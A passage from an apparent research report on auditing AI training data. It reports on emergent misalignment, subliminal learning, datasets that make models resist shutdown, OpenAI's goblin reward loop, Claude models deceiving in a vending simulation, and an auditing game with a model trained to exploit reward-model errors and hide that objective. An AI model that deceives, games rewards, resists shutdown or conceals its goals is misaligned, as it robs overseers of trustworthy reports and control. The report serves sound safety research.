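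The forecaster's AUC was 0.80, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Leading AI models that read some of the data and made a prediction scored between 0.48 and 0.65. When Chen and colleagues gave one of those models the four signals, its score rose to 0.785, although its probabilities were less accurate. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from breaking the question into parts rather than from the regression.

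A forecaster with an AUC of 0.80 would still raise many false alarms. On a test set with equal numbers of failures and non-failures, the forecaster was right 69.7% of the time. In the original test set, only about 22% of cases were failures. If the forecaster is equally accurate on both kinds of case, about 39% of its alarms on the original set would be correct. This might be good enough for choosing which datasets to examine more closely, but a developer who discarded every flagged dataset would throw away a lot of harmless data.

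The outcome is also a rough measure of behaviour. Chen and colleagues counted a failure as increased if, on 200 multiple-choice questions, the model chose the bad option more often than harmless training would explain. They then used the forecasts to remove examples from UltraChat, a public collection of conversations. On the multiple-choice questions, training on the remaining data added the least misbehaviour for all four models tested, with one tie. But deleting the same number of examples at random sometimes worked about as well. In longer conversations with an AI auditor, the advantage of forecast-based removal over leaving the data alone was too small to distinguish from chance.

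Reading the text may also reveal nothing useful if the examples look innocent to every reader, as Wang and colleagues' panda data did. The method is most promising when the data contain visible signs of a problem but nobody knows how far its effects will spread.

### Finding a behaviour that nobody named

These techniques are often grouped together, but most of them predict behaviours that an auditor has already thought of.

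| Technique | What it calculates | Must someone name the behaviour first? |
|---|---|---|
| Persona vectors | Average shift along a trait's direction | Yes |
| Data2Behavior (Wang and colleagues) | Change in the rate of a behaviour after injecting the data's average | Yes, to choose the test questions |
| Goodfire's method | Difference between preferred and rejected answers, by topic and concept | No |
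| Alignment forecasting | Probability that a failure will increase | Yes |

Predicting a named behaviour is still useful, because a list of traits can cover effects that no single example shows, which an ordinary data audit can't do. But the list includes only traits someone thought to put on it, so only Goodfire's method directly supports the claim that auditors can find effects nobody had thought of.

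Alignment forecasting might eventually do this too. Its regression relies almost entirely on the strongest push towards any failure, which suggests that it mostly detects whether a dataset is generally corrupting. Chen and colleagues propose fitting the forecaster without some kinds of failure, then checking whether it still flags datasets that cause them, but they leave that test for future work.

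Goodfire's search can find only concepts that the autoencoder has learned to separate. It works best on paired answers, although Bhalla and colleagues also tried a variant on unpaired ones. With 814 concepts and 512 topics, it produces more than 400,000 candidate combinations, and some will look important by chance. The method removes any candidate whose effect changes direction between two halves of the data, but an effect that is pure chance will point the same way in both halves about half the time. Ranking the remaining candidates by the smaller of their effects in the two halves helps more.

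Someone then has to read the top results and recognise a problem. The fan fiction was obviously odd, but a slight tendency to discourage tenants from complaining might look like politeness. A reviewer who had never rented a home could miss it.

Readers also can't tell from the published examples how often the search fails, since Bhalla and colleagues selected some of the most interesting and egregious ones. A blind test would be more informative. One team could plant twenty strange habits in a preference dataset, and another could search for them without knowing what they were. The number the second team missed would give auditors a first estimate of how much to trust a search that finds nothing.

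## Does data that pass an audit produce a harmless model?

Data that pass an audit do not reliably produce a harmless model. Researchers have trained models on data in which every example would pass a reasonable check, and the models still learned unwanted behaviors. It is much less clear how often this happens with ordinary data, because most of the evidence comes from datasets chosen or made to show an effect.

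A fault can sit in three places. Suppose a city council trains its tenants' chatbot on 1,000 questions and answers.

- **A flaw in an item.** One answer gives tenants 14 days to appeal when the rule says 28. An auditor can find this by comparing the answer with the rule.
- **A flaw in the mixture.** Every answer is right, but nearly all the questions in capital letters came from a file of rejected claims. The chatbot learns to turn down people who write in capitals. To find this, an auditor has to compare groups of answers and think of capital letters.
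- **A flaw in the relation between data and learner.** The answers are right and well balanced, but their old-fashioned wording makes one model talk like a 1950s rent collector. Another model learns from the same file and doesn't. The file alone can't tell an auditor which will happen.

Standard lists of data quality metrics mostly cover individual items. A few of ETSI's 18 metrics, such as coverage, concern the mix of items in the dataset, but only for groups that the auditor names. None of the 18 involves a model.

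### Good datasets that combine badly

Developers usually assemble post-training data from many smaller datasets, each with its own purpose. Ai2 used about 940,000 examples assembled this way to post-train its open model Tülu 3. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) call these datasets "chunks" and show that a model can learn incidental features that distinguish one chunk from the rest.

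One chunk of Tülu 3's training data includes about 250 questions like "When did James Watt invent the airplane?", with answers that say he didn't. The answers are all true, and they teach the model something useful. But after training, Tülu 3 also denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, which he did. An auditor who read 3,000 random examples would expect to find fewer than one of these questions, and would mark any they found as correct.

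To check the cause, Murray and colleagues trained models with different numbers of these examples. Removing some of the examples reduced false denials, and so did adding questions about real inventions. Every version still rejected more than 90% of the false inventions, so the repair had little downside.

They traced several other habits of Tülu 3 to its mixture.

| Pattern in the data | What Tülu 3 did |
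|---|---|
| "Elucidate" appears about 2,000 times, 85% of them in one coding dataset | Wrote code in reply to formally worded questions about language |
| 220 examples teach the model who made it | Sometimes said that Ai2 had made other companies' models |
| One maths dataset often combines LaTeX, a notation for formulas, with answers that use a Python tool | Used the tool, which it doesn't have, 50% more often when questions contained LaTeX, and made more mistakes |
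| Data-extraction tasks share a layout and ask for very short answers | Gave answers 70% shorter to logic questions in that layout, and its accuracy fell by 14% |

An auditor could have found the "elucidate" pattern by counting which words appear alongside code. But they would have had to count every word against every kind of answer, then recognise that the pairing of "elucidate" with code mattered. Murray and colleagues had an easier job because they saw the odd behaviour first and then looked for its source.

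Commercial models fail in similar ways. When Murray and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 5 + 8 = 13, it answered no and then gave 13 as the correct answer. They couldn't inspect Anthropic's training data, so they could only infer that the cause was the same. Their software searched for prompts that produce failures, so its results don't show how often ordinary users encounter them. But when the researchers reworded the prompts, most kinds of failure still occurred in tens of per cent of the answers.

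### When the mixture lacks something

Web text contains a lot about AI, including science fiction about murderous computers and research papers on how a model might deceive its developers. No standard list of data flaws includes such text. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether it affects how models behave.

The researchers trained four versions of a model with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), each on about 550 billion tokens. The versions differed only in the text about AI in their training data. The researchers then asked 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering two actions. One action was well behaved and the other was misaligned, meaning it went against what the developers wanted, such as by deceiving them to avoid being shut down. The table shows how often each version chose the misaligned action.

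| Pre-training data | Questions with matching documents | Questions without matching documents |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The added documents made up only about 1% of the tokens. Software wrote them to match one set of questions, so the last column is the fairer test, and the improvement there is similarly large. Adding good examples also worked much better than filtering, which flagged about 9% of the pre-training data.

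A model that chose between the two actions at random would score 50%. The ordinary model scored 45%, which is close to chance, so the study is stronger evidence that good examples help than that web text makes models behave badly. The gains from filtering still suggest that web text has some influence.

All four versions then received the same post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary version chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, and the version trained on examples of good behaviour chose it 9% of the time. Surprisingly, the version trained on extra documents about badly behaved AI also did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that post-training may correct a behaviour more easily if the model has already been trained on many examples of it.

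These figures warrant caution for several reasons. The models are small, the researchers trained each version only once, and choosing between two written options is very different from acting. The safety examples in the post-training data dealt mainly with misuse and toxic content, so they had limited bearing on these questions. The added documents also lowered scores on general ability tests by 2 to 4 points, and they didn't protect models against the effect of insecure code described below.

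Still, the result shows a limit of auditing by looking for bad content. Most of the improvement came from adding something that had been scarce, and an auditor can check for missing content only after someone has specified what the data should contain. Auditors could now check for enough examples of AI behaving well, although nobody knows how many are enough for a large model.

### Insecure code and broad hostility

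In 2025, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and others fine-tuned (further trained) GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. In the examples, users asked for ordinary programming help and received code with security holes, without any warning. The resulting model praised dictators and gave dangerous advice in reply to questions unrelated to programming. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

The rate of misaligned answers depends on which questions the model is asked. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, report that the original study found misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions picked because their answers were interesting, and 6% of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance.

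Insecure code is a known flaw that software can scan for, so an audit might well have caught this dataset. But the original study also had a second version of the data, in which users asked for the same insecure code for a security class, and with that version the hostility largely disappeared. An auditor who accurately counted security holes would have given both datasets the same score, and so could not have used the count to predict which model would turn hostile.

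Later studies found a less clear contrast between the original data and the teaching version. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that GPT-4.1 still became misaligned after training on the teaching version, but only when the test questions contained cues from the training data. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, trained a smaller, 14-billion-parameter model and didn't see the contrast. Its misalignment rates were 1.8% to 5.2% with the original data and 4.5% to 8.0% with the teaching version. The teaching requests clearly helped in the first experiment, but they don't always prevent misalignment.

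The choice of model matters at least as much. Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models. They trained separate copies of each model on insecure and secure code, to separate the effect of the flaw from that of training in general. They did this twice for the open models, with different random settings. GPT-4o became misaligned again. Only two of the 12 open models did so both times, and each had more than 200 billion parameters.

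The amount of training mattered too. In five of the seven open-model runs that produced misaligned models, Schreiber and Goldstein could have avoided measurable misalignment by stopping early, while keeping at least 90% of the skill being taught. OpenAI doesn't let outsiders save GPT-4o partway through training, so for that model they made each training step much smaller, which removed about three-quarters of the misalignment. Under hostile prompts, however, one of the two large models stopped early still behaved much like its fully trained version.

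Even ordinary details of the data can change the result. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes models that seemed to recover almost at once when researchers gave them a few good examples, but it attributes most of that quick recovery to a difference in the length of the answers. Two models with the same overall rate of misalignment may also have gone wrong in different ways, according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), which measures eight behaviours separately.

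### When ordinary tests look clean

Auditors have good reason to examine the data as well as test the model, because misalignment may appear only in contexts that the tests don't cover. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and 80% were normal dishes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to general questions, but when someone said they were bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

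They found the same pattern with insecure code. After training on data that was 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversations, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the usual questions less than 0.4% of the time, but 22.3% of the time when told to format its answers as Python code. Training on 10,000 helpful conversations afterwards didn't remove the problem either.

A data audit would have worked better on the recipes. If a fifth of them contain poison, an auditor who reads 14 at random has a 96% chance of seeing at least one that does. The auditor might not predict that the model would become hostile about boats, but would surely object to the poison. Knowing what the data contain also helps a tester choose which prompts to try.

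### Old bird names and lists of numbers

Outdated bird names are harder to object to than poisonous recipes, but when Betley and others trained models on them, the models began to answer as if it were the nineteenth century. An auditor checking accuracy might have marked the names as out of date and expected the model to get some birds wrong, but few would have predicted the wider change.

This is known as weird generalisation. A plausible explanation is that the data carry information about who would write them. For example, people who used those bird names mostly lived a long time ago. Nadaf describes a version of this idea, in which the model infers what the author is like from narrow training data and applies that conclusion everywhere.

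Political opinions may spread in a similar way. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) examines cases where developers deliberately teach a model one narrow stance and the model learns a broad ideology as a side effect, even though each training example could be exactly what the developers wanted.

In subliminal learning, the training data seem unrelated to the trait. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual experiment.

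1. Researchers tell one model, the teacher, that it loves a certain animal.
2. The teacher continues lists of random three-digit numbers.
3. Software discards any answer that contains something other than numbers and separators.
4. A second model, the student, trains on 10,000 of the remaining lists.
5. Researchers ask the student for its favourite animal.

The student often names the teacher's animal. No list of content flaws could catch this, since the dataset contains nothing but numbers.

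But the effect depends heavily on how the student trains. LoRA, a common way to save computing power, leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small add-on. The add-on's "rank" sets how complex it can be. These are the results for one student, Qwen2.5-7B, when the trait was a love of wolves. Before training, it mentioned wolves 8.9% of the time.

| LoRA rank | Answers that mention wolves |
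|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0% |
| 8 | 20.8% |
| 32 | 50.4% |
| 128 | 37.1% |
| 512 | 10.3% |

The same recipe for making data therefore produced a wolf effect that ranged from strong to absent. At rank 32, the figure fell to 12.9% when the researchers left out the standard opening instruction the student had seen during training. Subliminal learning disappeared when they trained the whole model instead of an add-on.

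Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile by-product of LoRA. That's partly reassuring, but many developers use LoRA. Earlier researchers also found subliminal learning in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 when training them through OpenAI's service, whose methods OpenAI doesn't disclose. An auditor can't certify the lists of numbers as safe or unsafe without knowing which model will learn from them and how.

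### Can experts see a side effect coming?

Perhaps these effects look surprising only because nobody had read the data with the right question in mind. In November 2026, researchers from Transluce, an AI research group, and the University of California, Berkeley, tested this in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026). They had a collection of small datasets, each with about 150 questions and answers, that give a model some unwelcome habit. One consists of everyday questions unrelated to distress, but a model trained on it responded to criticism with repeated apologies.

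Ye and colleagues asked 25 machine learning researchers, mostly PhD students, to read datasets and pick which of eight behaviours each one would cause. The options included resisting shutdown, threatening the user, recommending academic careers and acting like someone from the nineteenth century. Participants saw ten examples at first and could open all 150. Ye and colleagues excluded four people who failed to recognise a dataset that openly displayed its behaviour. The other 21 made 168 predictions on 64 datasets, taking a median of 2.6 minutes per prediction.

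GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, did the same task three times for each dataset.

| What counts as correct | Researchers | GPT-5.6 Sol | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any behaviour that the dataset causes | 63% | 86% | 50% |
| Only the target behaviour | 21% | 57% | 12.5% |

The target is the one behaviour that Ye and colleagues wanted the dataset to cause. They had planned to accept only that answer, so a random guess would have had a one in eight chance of being correct. After the test, they found that many datasets cause several behaviours, so they trained two more models on each dataset and also accepted any behaviour that both models showed clearly more often than the untrained model. On average, about half of the eight options then counted as correct.

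The broader scoring fairly credits someone who names a real side effect, but it also rewards guessing. Of the 64 datasets, 43 made the model resist shutdown, so someone who answered "resisting shutdown" every time, without opening any of the datasets, would have scored at least 67%, higher than the researchers. GPT-5.6 Sol also benefited from this. It missed the target in 82 of its 192 attempts. In 64 of those 82, it answered "resisting shutdown", and 44 of these answers counted as correct.

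The second row is therefore more informative. The researchers beat guessing by about 8 points, with a margin of error of roughly 7 points either way, so they could barely do the task. The AI model did much better, beating guessing by about 45 points, but it still missed the target more than two times in five.

A real auditor wouldn't have eight options to choose from. Ye and colleagues also asked Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, to read each dataset and name up to four likely effects in its own words. Its best guess fully matched the target for 19% of the datasets and partly matched it for another 37%. Claude is therefore useful for screening, but if it names no harmful effect, an auditor still couldn't conclude that the dataset is harmless.

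The test has other limits. Two or three minutes is very little time for an audit, and someone with a day and some software might do better. On the other hand, real post-training datasets are thousands of times larger, so nobody could read them all. Every dataset in the test was synthetic, and Ye and colleagues had selected them for their side effects, so the results don't show how often ordinary data have any. (It does happen in practice, as Anthropic learned from the business-skills data behind Claude Opus 4.7.)

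The effects were also modest. A judge scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how clearly it showed the behaviour, and typical averages were around 0.1. When Ye and colleagues retrained a model on 540 datasets from a later, stricter version of the collection, only 66% reproduced their target effect by the same strict standard. Some effects may have little to do with the particular dataset, since training on random ordinary data also increased a few of the behaviours. Ye and colleagues think so many of their datasets caused resistance to shutdown because training made the small model more willing to engage with questions about shutdown, which the untrained model often answered with a stock disclaimer.

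Even so, 72% of the original datasets had the same effect on all five other small models tested. Among the datasets whose targets every AI reader had missed, 53% did. The effects that were hardest to predict from the text also seem to depend more on which model is trained.

### Ordinary learning may explain it

One reply is that this is less strange than it sounds, because machine learning depends on models applying what they learn to new cases, and they carry over bad habits in the same way as good ones. If researchers can work out the rules for how this happens, they may be able to predict a dataset's side effects and add them to an audit.

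Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue this most directly. They took the original model, before any harmful training, and recorded its activations for the training prompts and for 822 test prompts. They averaged the activations for the training prompts to get a centre, c, and measured how far each test prompt's activations, a, lay from it:

distance = 1 − (a · c) / (|a| × |c|)

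Here |a| and |c| are the lengths of the vectors a and c. If c is (5, 0), a prompt at (4, 3) has a distance of 1 − 20/25 = 0.2, and one at (0, 2) has a distance of 1.

They then trained the models on harmful data, such as insecure code or bad medical advice, and scored the models' answers for "evilness". Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average correlation between distance and evilness was −0.73, so prompts closer to the training data tended to get worse answers. Before the harmful training, there was almost no correlation. The original model's activations could therefore be used to predict roughly which prompts would lead to misbehaviour.

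The data's format also affected misalignment, which fell by 52.5% on average when Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code, or code as advice, without changing the content. This fits the fishing example, in which bad behaviour appeared only on topics close to that of the bad data.

The distance would predict any single answer less well than the correlation suggests, because Li and colleagues averaged the scores in groups of up to 20 similar prompts and reported the best-performing layer of each model. The distance also failed as a predictor when they added a few random characters to a question or paraphrased it, even though such changes could greatly alter the answers. A more elaborate measure worked better on these altered questions, but they had to fit it to the behaviour of models that had already gone through the harmful training.

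Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found another regularity. They trained five models on bad answers about one subject, such as medicine, and measured how often the models gave unsafe answers about that subject and about others, such as home repairs. The two rates follow nearly a straight line once each is converted to a position on a bell curve:

Φ⁻¹(rate on the other subject) = α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate on the training subject)

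Φ⁻¹ turns a share into a number of standard deviations from the middle, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Suppose earlier models gave α = −0.5 and β = 0.8. If a new model gives unsafe medical answers 84% of the time, the formula gives −0.5 + 0.8 = 0.3, which converts back to a predicted rate of 62% for unsafe answers about home repairs. If the medical rate is 50%, the predicted rate for home repairs is 31%.

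To test this, Mukherjee and colleagues fitted the line to four models and used it to predict the fifth. The line typically explained 94% of the variation in the new model for flattery, but only 67% for unsafe answers. OLMo-3-7B was a clear exception. Its unsafe behaviour spread from extreme sports to medicine much less than the other models' did.

They also found that training only the last three layers of a model still taught it the narrow behaviour, but unsafe answers spread less to other subjects. The data were identical, so inspecting the data alone could not have measured this harm either.

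Researchers don't agree on why the spread happens. Li and colleagues reject the popular idea that the model adopts an evil character. Models they simply told to be evil didn't show the same pattern of distance on average, though individual models varied widely. Nadaf found evidence for something closer to a character. Before any harmful training, a 14-billion-parameter model already had a shared set of directions in its activations that separated reckless speakers from careful ones in four unrelated subjects. Blocking those directions during training cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, but also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour. Both accounts could be partly right, since a model might draw on an existing character mainly for prompts that resemble the training data.

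Both prediction studies began with data that visibly contained bad answers, so they help an auditor who has found a flaw and wants to know how far the damage will spread. They are much less useful to an auditor who has a list of numbers, or 250 true statements about inventors, and doesn't know whether there is any damage to predict. The forecasting methods that start from the data are meant for this second case, but so far they work best on behaviours that somebody has already named.

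In the meantime, a developer could train a small model on the data and test it with prompts that resemble the training examples. This would probably catch a good deal of the harm from chunky mixtures, but it might miss the harm from insecure code, since the only open models that reliably became hostile were among the largest that Schreiber and Goldstein tried.

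## Does finding the cause of a harm require the data?

People can usually notice a harm, and often stop it, without seeing the training data. But developers have generally needed the data or the rewards to find out why a model misbehaved and to keep the fault out of the next model. In the best-documented cases, they knew what to search for only after somebody had noticed the behaviour.

Suppose a city council's chatbot starts telling tenants that they have no right to appeal. A tester can confirm this in an afternoon, and the council can instruct the chatbot to send all questions about appeals to a person. Neither step requires the training data. But without it, the tester can't tell whether the chatbot learned this from wrong answers, from a file of rejected claims, or from reviewers who preferred short replies. Each cause needs a different repair, and if the council trains a new chatbot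 on the same data, the fault may return in its answers about deposits.

The dispute is about harms that come from what a model has learned. Some harms, such as managers no longer reading job applications, have no cause in the data.

### How OpenAI traced the goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes one search for a cause from beginning to end. The incident inspired the goblins that Bhalla and colleagues planted. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI began checking for specific verbal habits, and a safety researcher who had seen a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked to include both words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" had risen 52%.

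That request turned an unknown behaviour into a flaw that OpenAI could search for. The company had only had complaints about tone, with nothing definite to count, but now anyone there could count two words in any set of answers or training examples. This was partly luck, because one employee happened to have noticed the words and they are rare enough to stand out. A habit of agreeing with people slightly too quickly would have been much harder to count.

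The increase didn't look alarming, and OpenAI found the cause only months later, after mentions rose further with GPT-5.4. It then discovered that many were in responses to users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality, an optional setting that told the model to be playful. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, so goblins came up about 78 times as often in a Nerdy response as in any other.

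So far OpenAI had needed only the model's answers and the users' settings. An investigator who stopped there would probably have blamed the Nerdy instructions, which asked for "playful use of language", and recommended dropping the personality. That would have been only a partial fix, because GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality but mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did.

OpenAI found the reason in its training records. In reinforcement learning, a model tries out answers and a reward scores each one. OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets examined, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the answers with the creature words higher. OpenAI also tracked the habit during training and found that as mentions rose with the Nerdy instructions, they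 rose by nearly the same proportion without them.

OpenAI attributes the habit to a feedback loop. The reward encouraged answers that mentioned goblins, some of the model's answers became training examples for a later stage, and the model then mentioned goblins more often. A search of GPT-5.5's example answers found many goblins and gremlins. Further investigation also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as part of the habit, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

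OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered examples with creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so OpenAI had to add an instruction to suppress the goblins when the model is used in Codex. An instruction like that needs no training data, but it leaves the habit in the model. OpenAI also published a command that removes the instruction for users who want the goblins.

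The account would be stronger if OpenAI had also reported training a model without the reward and counting how often it mentioned goblins. Comparing answers to the same task is still fairly good evidence, because it rules out the possibility that some tasks are just more likely to produce mentions of goblins. A data audit before training would almost certainly have missed the problem, since no standard list of flaws includes goblins and a single mention in an answer is harmless.

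### What Claude lost with its business training

Anthropic also traced misbehaviour to a model's training, but fixing it meant giving up more. Claude Opus 4.7 had been trained in business skills and in coping with adversarial agents, such as other AI systems that try to cheat it. Anthropic says in the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, a document published with the model, that it found this training had inadvertently contributed to misaligned behaviour, including dishonesty. It left the training out of Opus 4.8.

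The effect showed up in Vending-Bench, a simulation in which a model runs a vending machine business. Opus 4.8 did not repeat Opus 4.7's misbehaviour, but it made less money, fell for more scams and negotiated worse deals. It was also somewhat easier to mislead with instructions hidden in the material it reads, possibly for the same reason. Anthropic says it is working on training that restores the business skills without the dishonesty.

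The two models differ in other ways, so the missing training may not account for all of the lost income. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, a post by Andon Labs, which runs the simulation, reports that Opus 4.8 did much better when set to reason less, though still worse than Opus 4.7. On the highest reasoning setting, it used about five times as many reasoning tokens as Opus 4.7 and had to condense its records more than twice as often. Andon Labs suspects it lost track of things. The gain in honesty could also have more than one cause. Andon Labs had seen deceptive business practices from Opus 4.6 and another model, Mythos Preview, while the system card's example concerns only Opus 4.7.

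A later model, Claude Opus 5, set a Vending-Bench record while inventing supplier bids, breaking truces and ignoring refunds, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). Anyone who runs the simulation can see that this kind of behaviour has returned, but not whether similar training was used again.

### Estimating the influence of one example

OpenAI had a word to search for, and Anthropic had a distinct block of training to suspect, but developers often have neither. Data attribution tries to estimate which training examples caused a behaviour, whatever those examples look like.

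The obvious method is to remove one example, retrain the model and see what changes. For a dataset of 378,000 examples, that would take 378,000 training runs. An influence function estimates the result without retraining:

change in f if example z is removed ≈ (1/n) × ∇f · H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here n is the number of training examples, f is the behaviour of interest, such as the probability of a harmful answer, and L(z) is the model's error on example z. ∇L(z) lists how that error changes as each of the model's parameters changes, and ∇f does the same for the behaviour. The Hessian, H, describes how sharply the average error over the whole dataset curves as the parameters change. The formula includes H because removing one example barely moves a parameter that many other examples hold in place. An example therefore has a large influence if it pushed on parameters that the behaviour depends on and that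 the rest of the data didn't hold in place.

For example, a model with a single parameter, θ, might predict that every housing repair will take θ days. If the error on a repair that took x days is ½(θ − x)², training the model on 100 past repairs that took 5 days on average sets θ to 5. For one of those repairs, which took 9 days, ∇L(z) is 5 − 9 = −4, and H is 1. The behaviour is the prediction itself, so ∇f is also 1. The formula gives −4/100, a drop of 0.04 days. Removing the repair and recalculating the average gives a drop of 0.0404 days, which is very close to the estimate.

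The formula is much harder to apply to large models because H has an entry for every pair of parameters. For a model with 7 billion parameters, that is about 49 billion billion entries, so researchers use approximations. The formula also assumes that training has settled at the lowest possible error and that the removal changes little, and neither is quite true when a developer removes thousands of examples from a large model. The convincing test of any attribution method is to change the examples it identifies as the cause, retrain the model, and check whether the behaviour goes away.

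### A cheaper ranking, tested by retraining

Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* reports such a test on OLMo 2 7B, an open model from Ai2. After training on preference data, the model complied with some harmful requests that included an instruction about style or format. One example was a request to spread false information about a competitor in no more than 50 words. The version from just before that training refused these requests, and both versions refused when the researchers removed the formatting instruction. Nobody had planted this fault, so the test is more realistic than one that uses a poisoned dataset.

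The method looks for training pairs that push the model in the direction in which it actually changed.

1. Collect prompts on which the earlier version refuses and the later one complies. Goodfire used 150.
2. Run both answers through the earlier version, and subtract the activations for the refusal from those for the compliant answer. The average of these differences is the probe, b.
3. For each training pair, subtract the activations for the rejected answer from those for the preferred one. Call the result d.
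4. Rank the pairs by how closely d points in the same direction as b:

score = (b · d) / (|b| × |d|)

If b is (3, 4), a pair with d = (4, 3) scores 24/25 = 0.96, so training on it should encourage the fault. A pair with d = (−4, 3) scores zero. The highest real score was about 0.59. The method resembles the use of persona vectors, but it starts from an observed change, so nobody has to choose a trait.

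Goodfire then altered the 378,000 training pairs in three ways and retrained the model each time.

| Change to the data | Fall in harmful answers | Effect on other abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-scoring pairs | 63% | No harm to maths or instruction following, and no rise in needless refusals |
| Swap the preferred and rejected answers in those pairs | 78% | Slightly worse at maths |
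| Remove answers by the four worst of the 20 AI models that wrote the data | 84% | No loss in maths |

The five highest-scoring pairs contained requests for crude or mocking writing, mostly comic stories about celebrities and fictional characters. In each pair, the preferred answer complied and the rejected one refused. None of the requests involved business competitors, so an auditor who searched the data for the harmful request itself would have missed these pairs.

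Goodfire thinks many of these pairs carry the wrong label. If so, they would count as an ordinary known flaw, but only after the ranking had been used to find them. Whether a label is wrong also depends on what the developer wants. In one of the top five pairs, the prompt requested a poem mocking a public figure's appearance, and swapping the labels would teach the model to refuse some satire.

Ranking the whole dataset cost about $30 in computing time. A gradient-based approximation to influence cost about $320, and paying an AI judge to compare the toxicity of each pair's answers cost $500. The $30 excludes the cost of building the probe. To find suitable prompts, Goodfire generated 8,000 candidates and had both versions answer each one 100 times with the formatting instruction and 100 times without. Another AI model scored all 3.2 million answers, so the first use must have cost far more.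 The two rival methods also did better when Goodfire removed only a small number of pairs.

Simple methods can work well when harmful examples are easy to recognize. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) used attribution to find which harmful examples contribute most to emergent misalignment, and checked the results by retraining. They also found consequential examples by scoring how harmful each one seemed, without using the model's internals. The attribution scores worked best for the model that produced them and only partly carried over to others, so an auditor who has the data but a different model may blame the wrong examples.

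### When the model's internals suggest what to search for

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian, Arabic or another language to prompts written entirely in English. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic found out why, using a tool made of two language models. One turns activations into a written description, and the other rebuilds the activations from the description alone. Both are trained to make the rebuilt activations more accurate, which encourages informative descriptions.

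In one case, the descriptions suggested that the model had treated the user as a native Russian speaker writing in English. To test whether the prompt's mention of vodka was the cause, the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", but the model still answered in Russian. They looked in the training data and found malformed examples, with prompts translated into English and answers left in the original language.

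The descriptions often get details wrong, so the training examples were important confirmation. In hindsight, the fault is easy to test for. Language-identification software could have compared the language of each prompt with that of its answer before training, if anyone had thought to run it. Murray and colleagues find this sort of result reassuring because developers can in principle fix a behaviour that has an identifiable cause.

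### Four teams and a hidden objective

All of these investigators had the data, so their success doesn't show what they could have found without it. Anthropic's 2025 auditing game comes closer to a comparison. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave four teams a model with a hidden objective, but gave only three of them its training data.

The secret concerned reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training by imitating human judgements. The researchers had an AI model write fake articles, memos and research papers about 52 invented errors that reward models supposedly make. One is that they score recipes higher for including chocolate, even when it doesn't belong. After training Claude 3.5 Haiku on these documents, the researchers trained it to exploit 47 of the errors. It also began to exploit the other five, which suggests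 that it had learned a general objective of pleasing reward models and not just 47 habits. The researchers also trained it to hide this objective.

To win, a team had to explain the cause of the odd behaviour and list more than 90% of the errors. The hours in the table are the time the team took to discover that the model knew about the invented errors.

| Team | What it could use | Researcher-hours | Result |
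|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Data and the model's internals | 1.5 | Won |
| 2 | Data and the model's internals | 31 | Won |
| 3 | Data and the model's internals, but no sparse autoencoders | 10 | Won |
| 4 | Conversations with the model only | More than 70 | Failed |

All three winning teams succeeded by finding the fake documents. A single researcher on Team 1 gave the model a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors" and checked which sparse autoencoder features activated. After examining almost 200 features, the researcher found one that responded to text about reward models' errors. Team 2 spent longer cataloguing strange behaviour, then found a similar feature.

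Team 3 wrote the beginning of the model's answer for it, as if the model were making private notes on what not to mention. Some of the continuations brought up reward models and an Oxford study. The team was about to search the data for those terms when another search got there first. It had looked up two invented names from a training example, and one of them also appeared in a fake document. (AI models reuse the same few names when they make up characters.)

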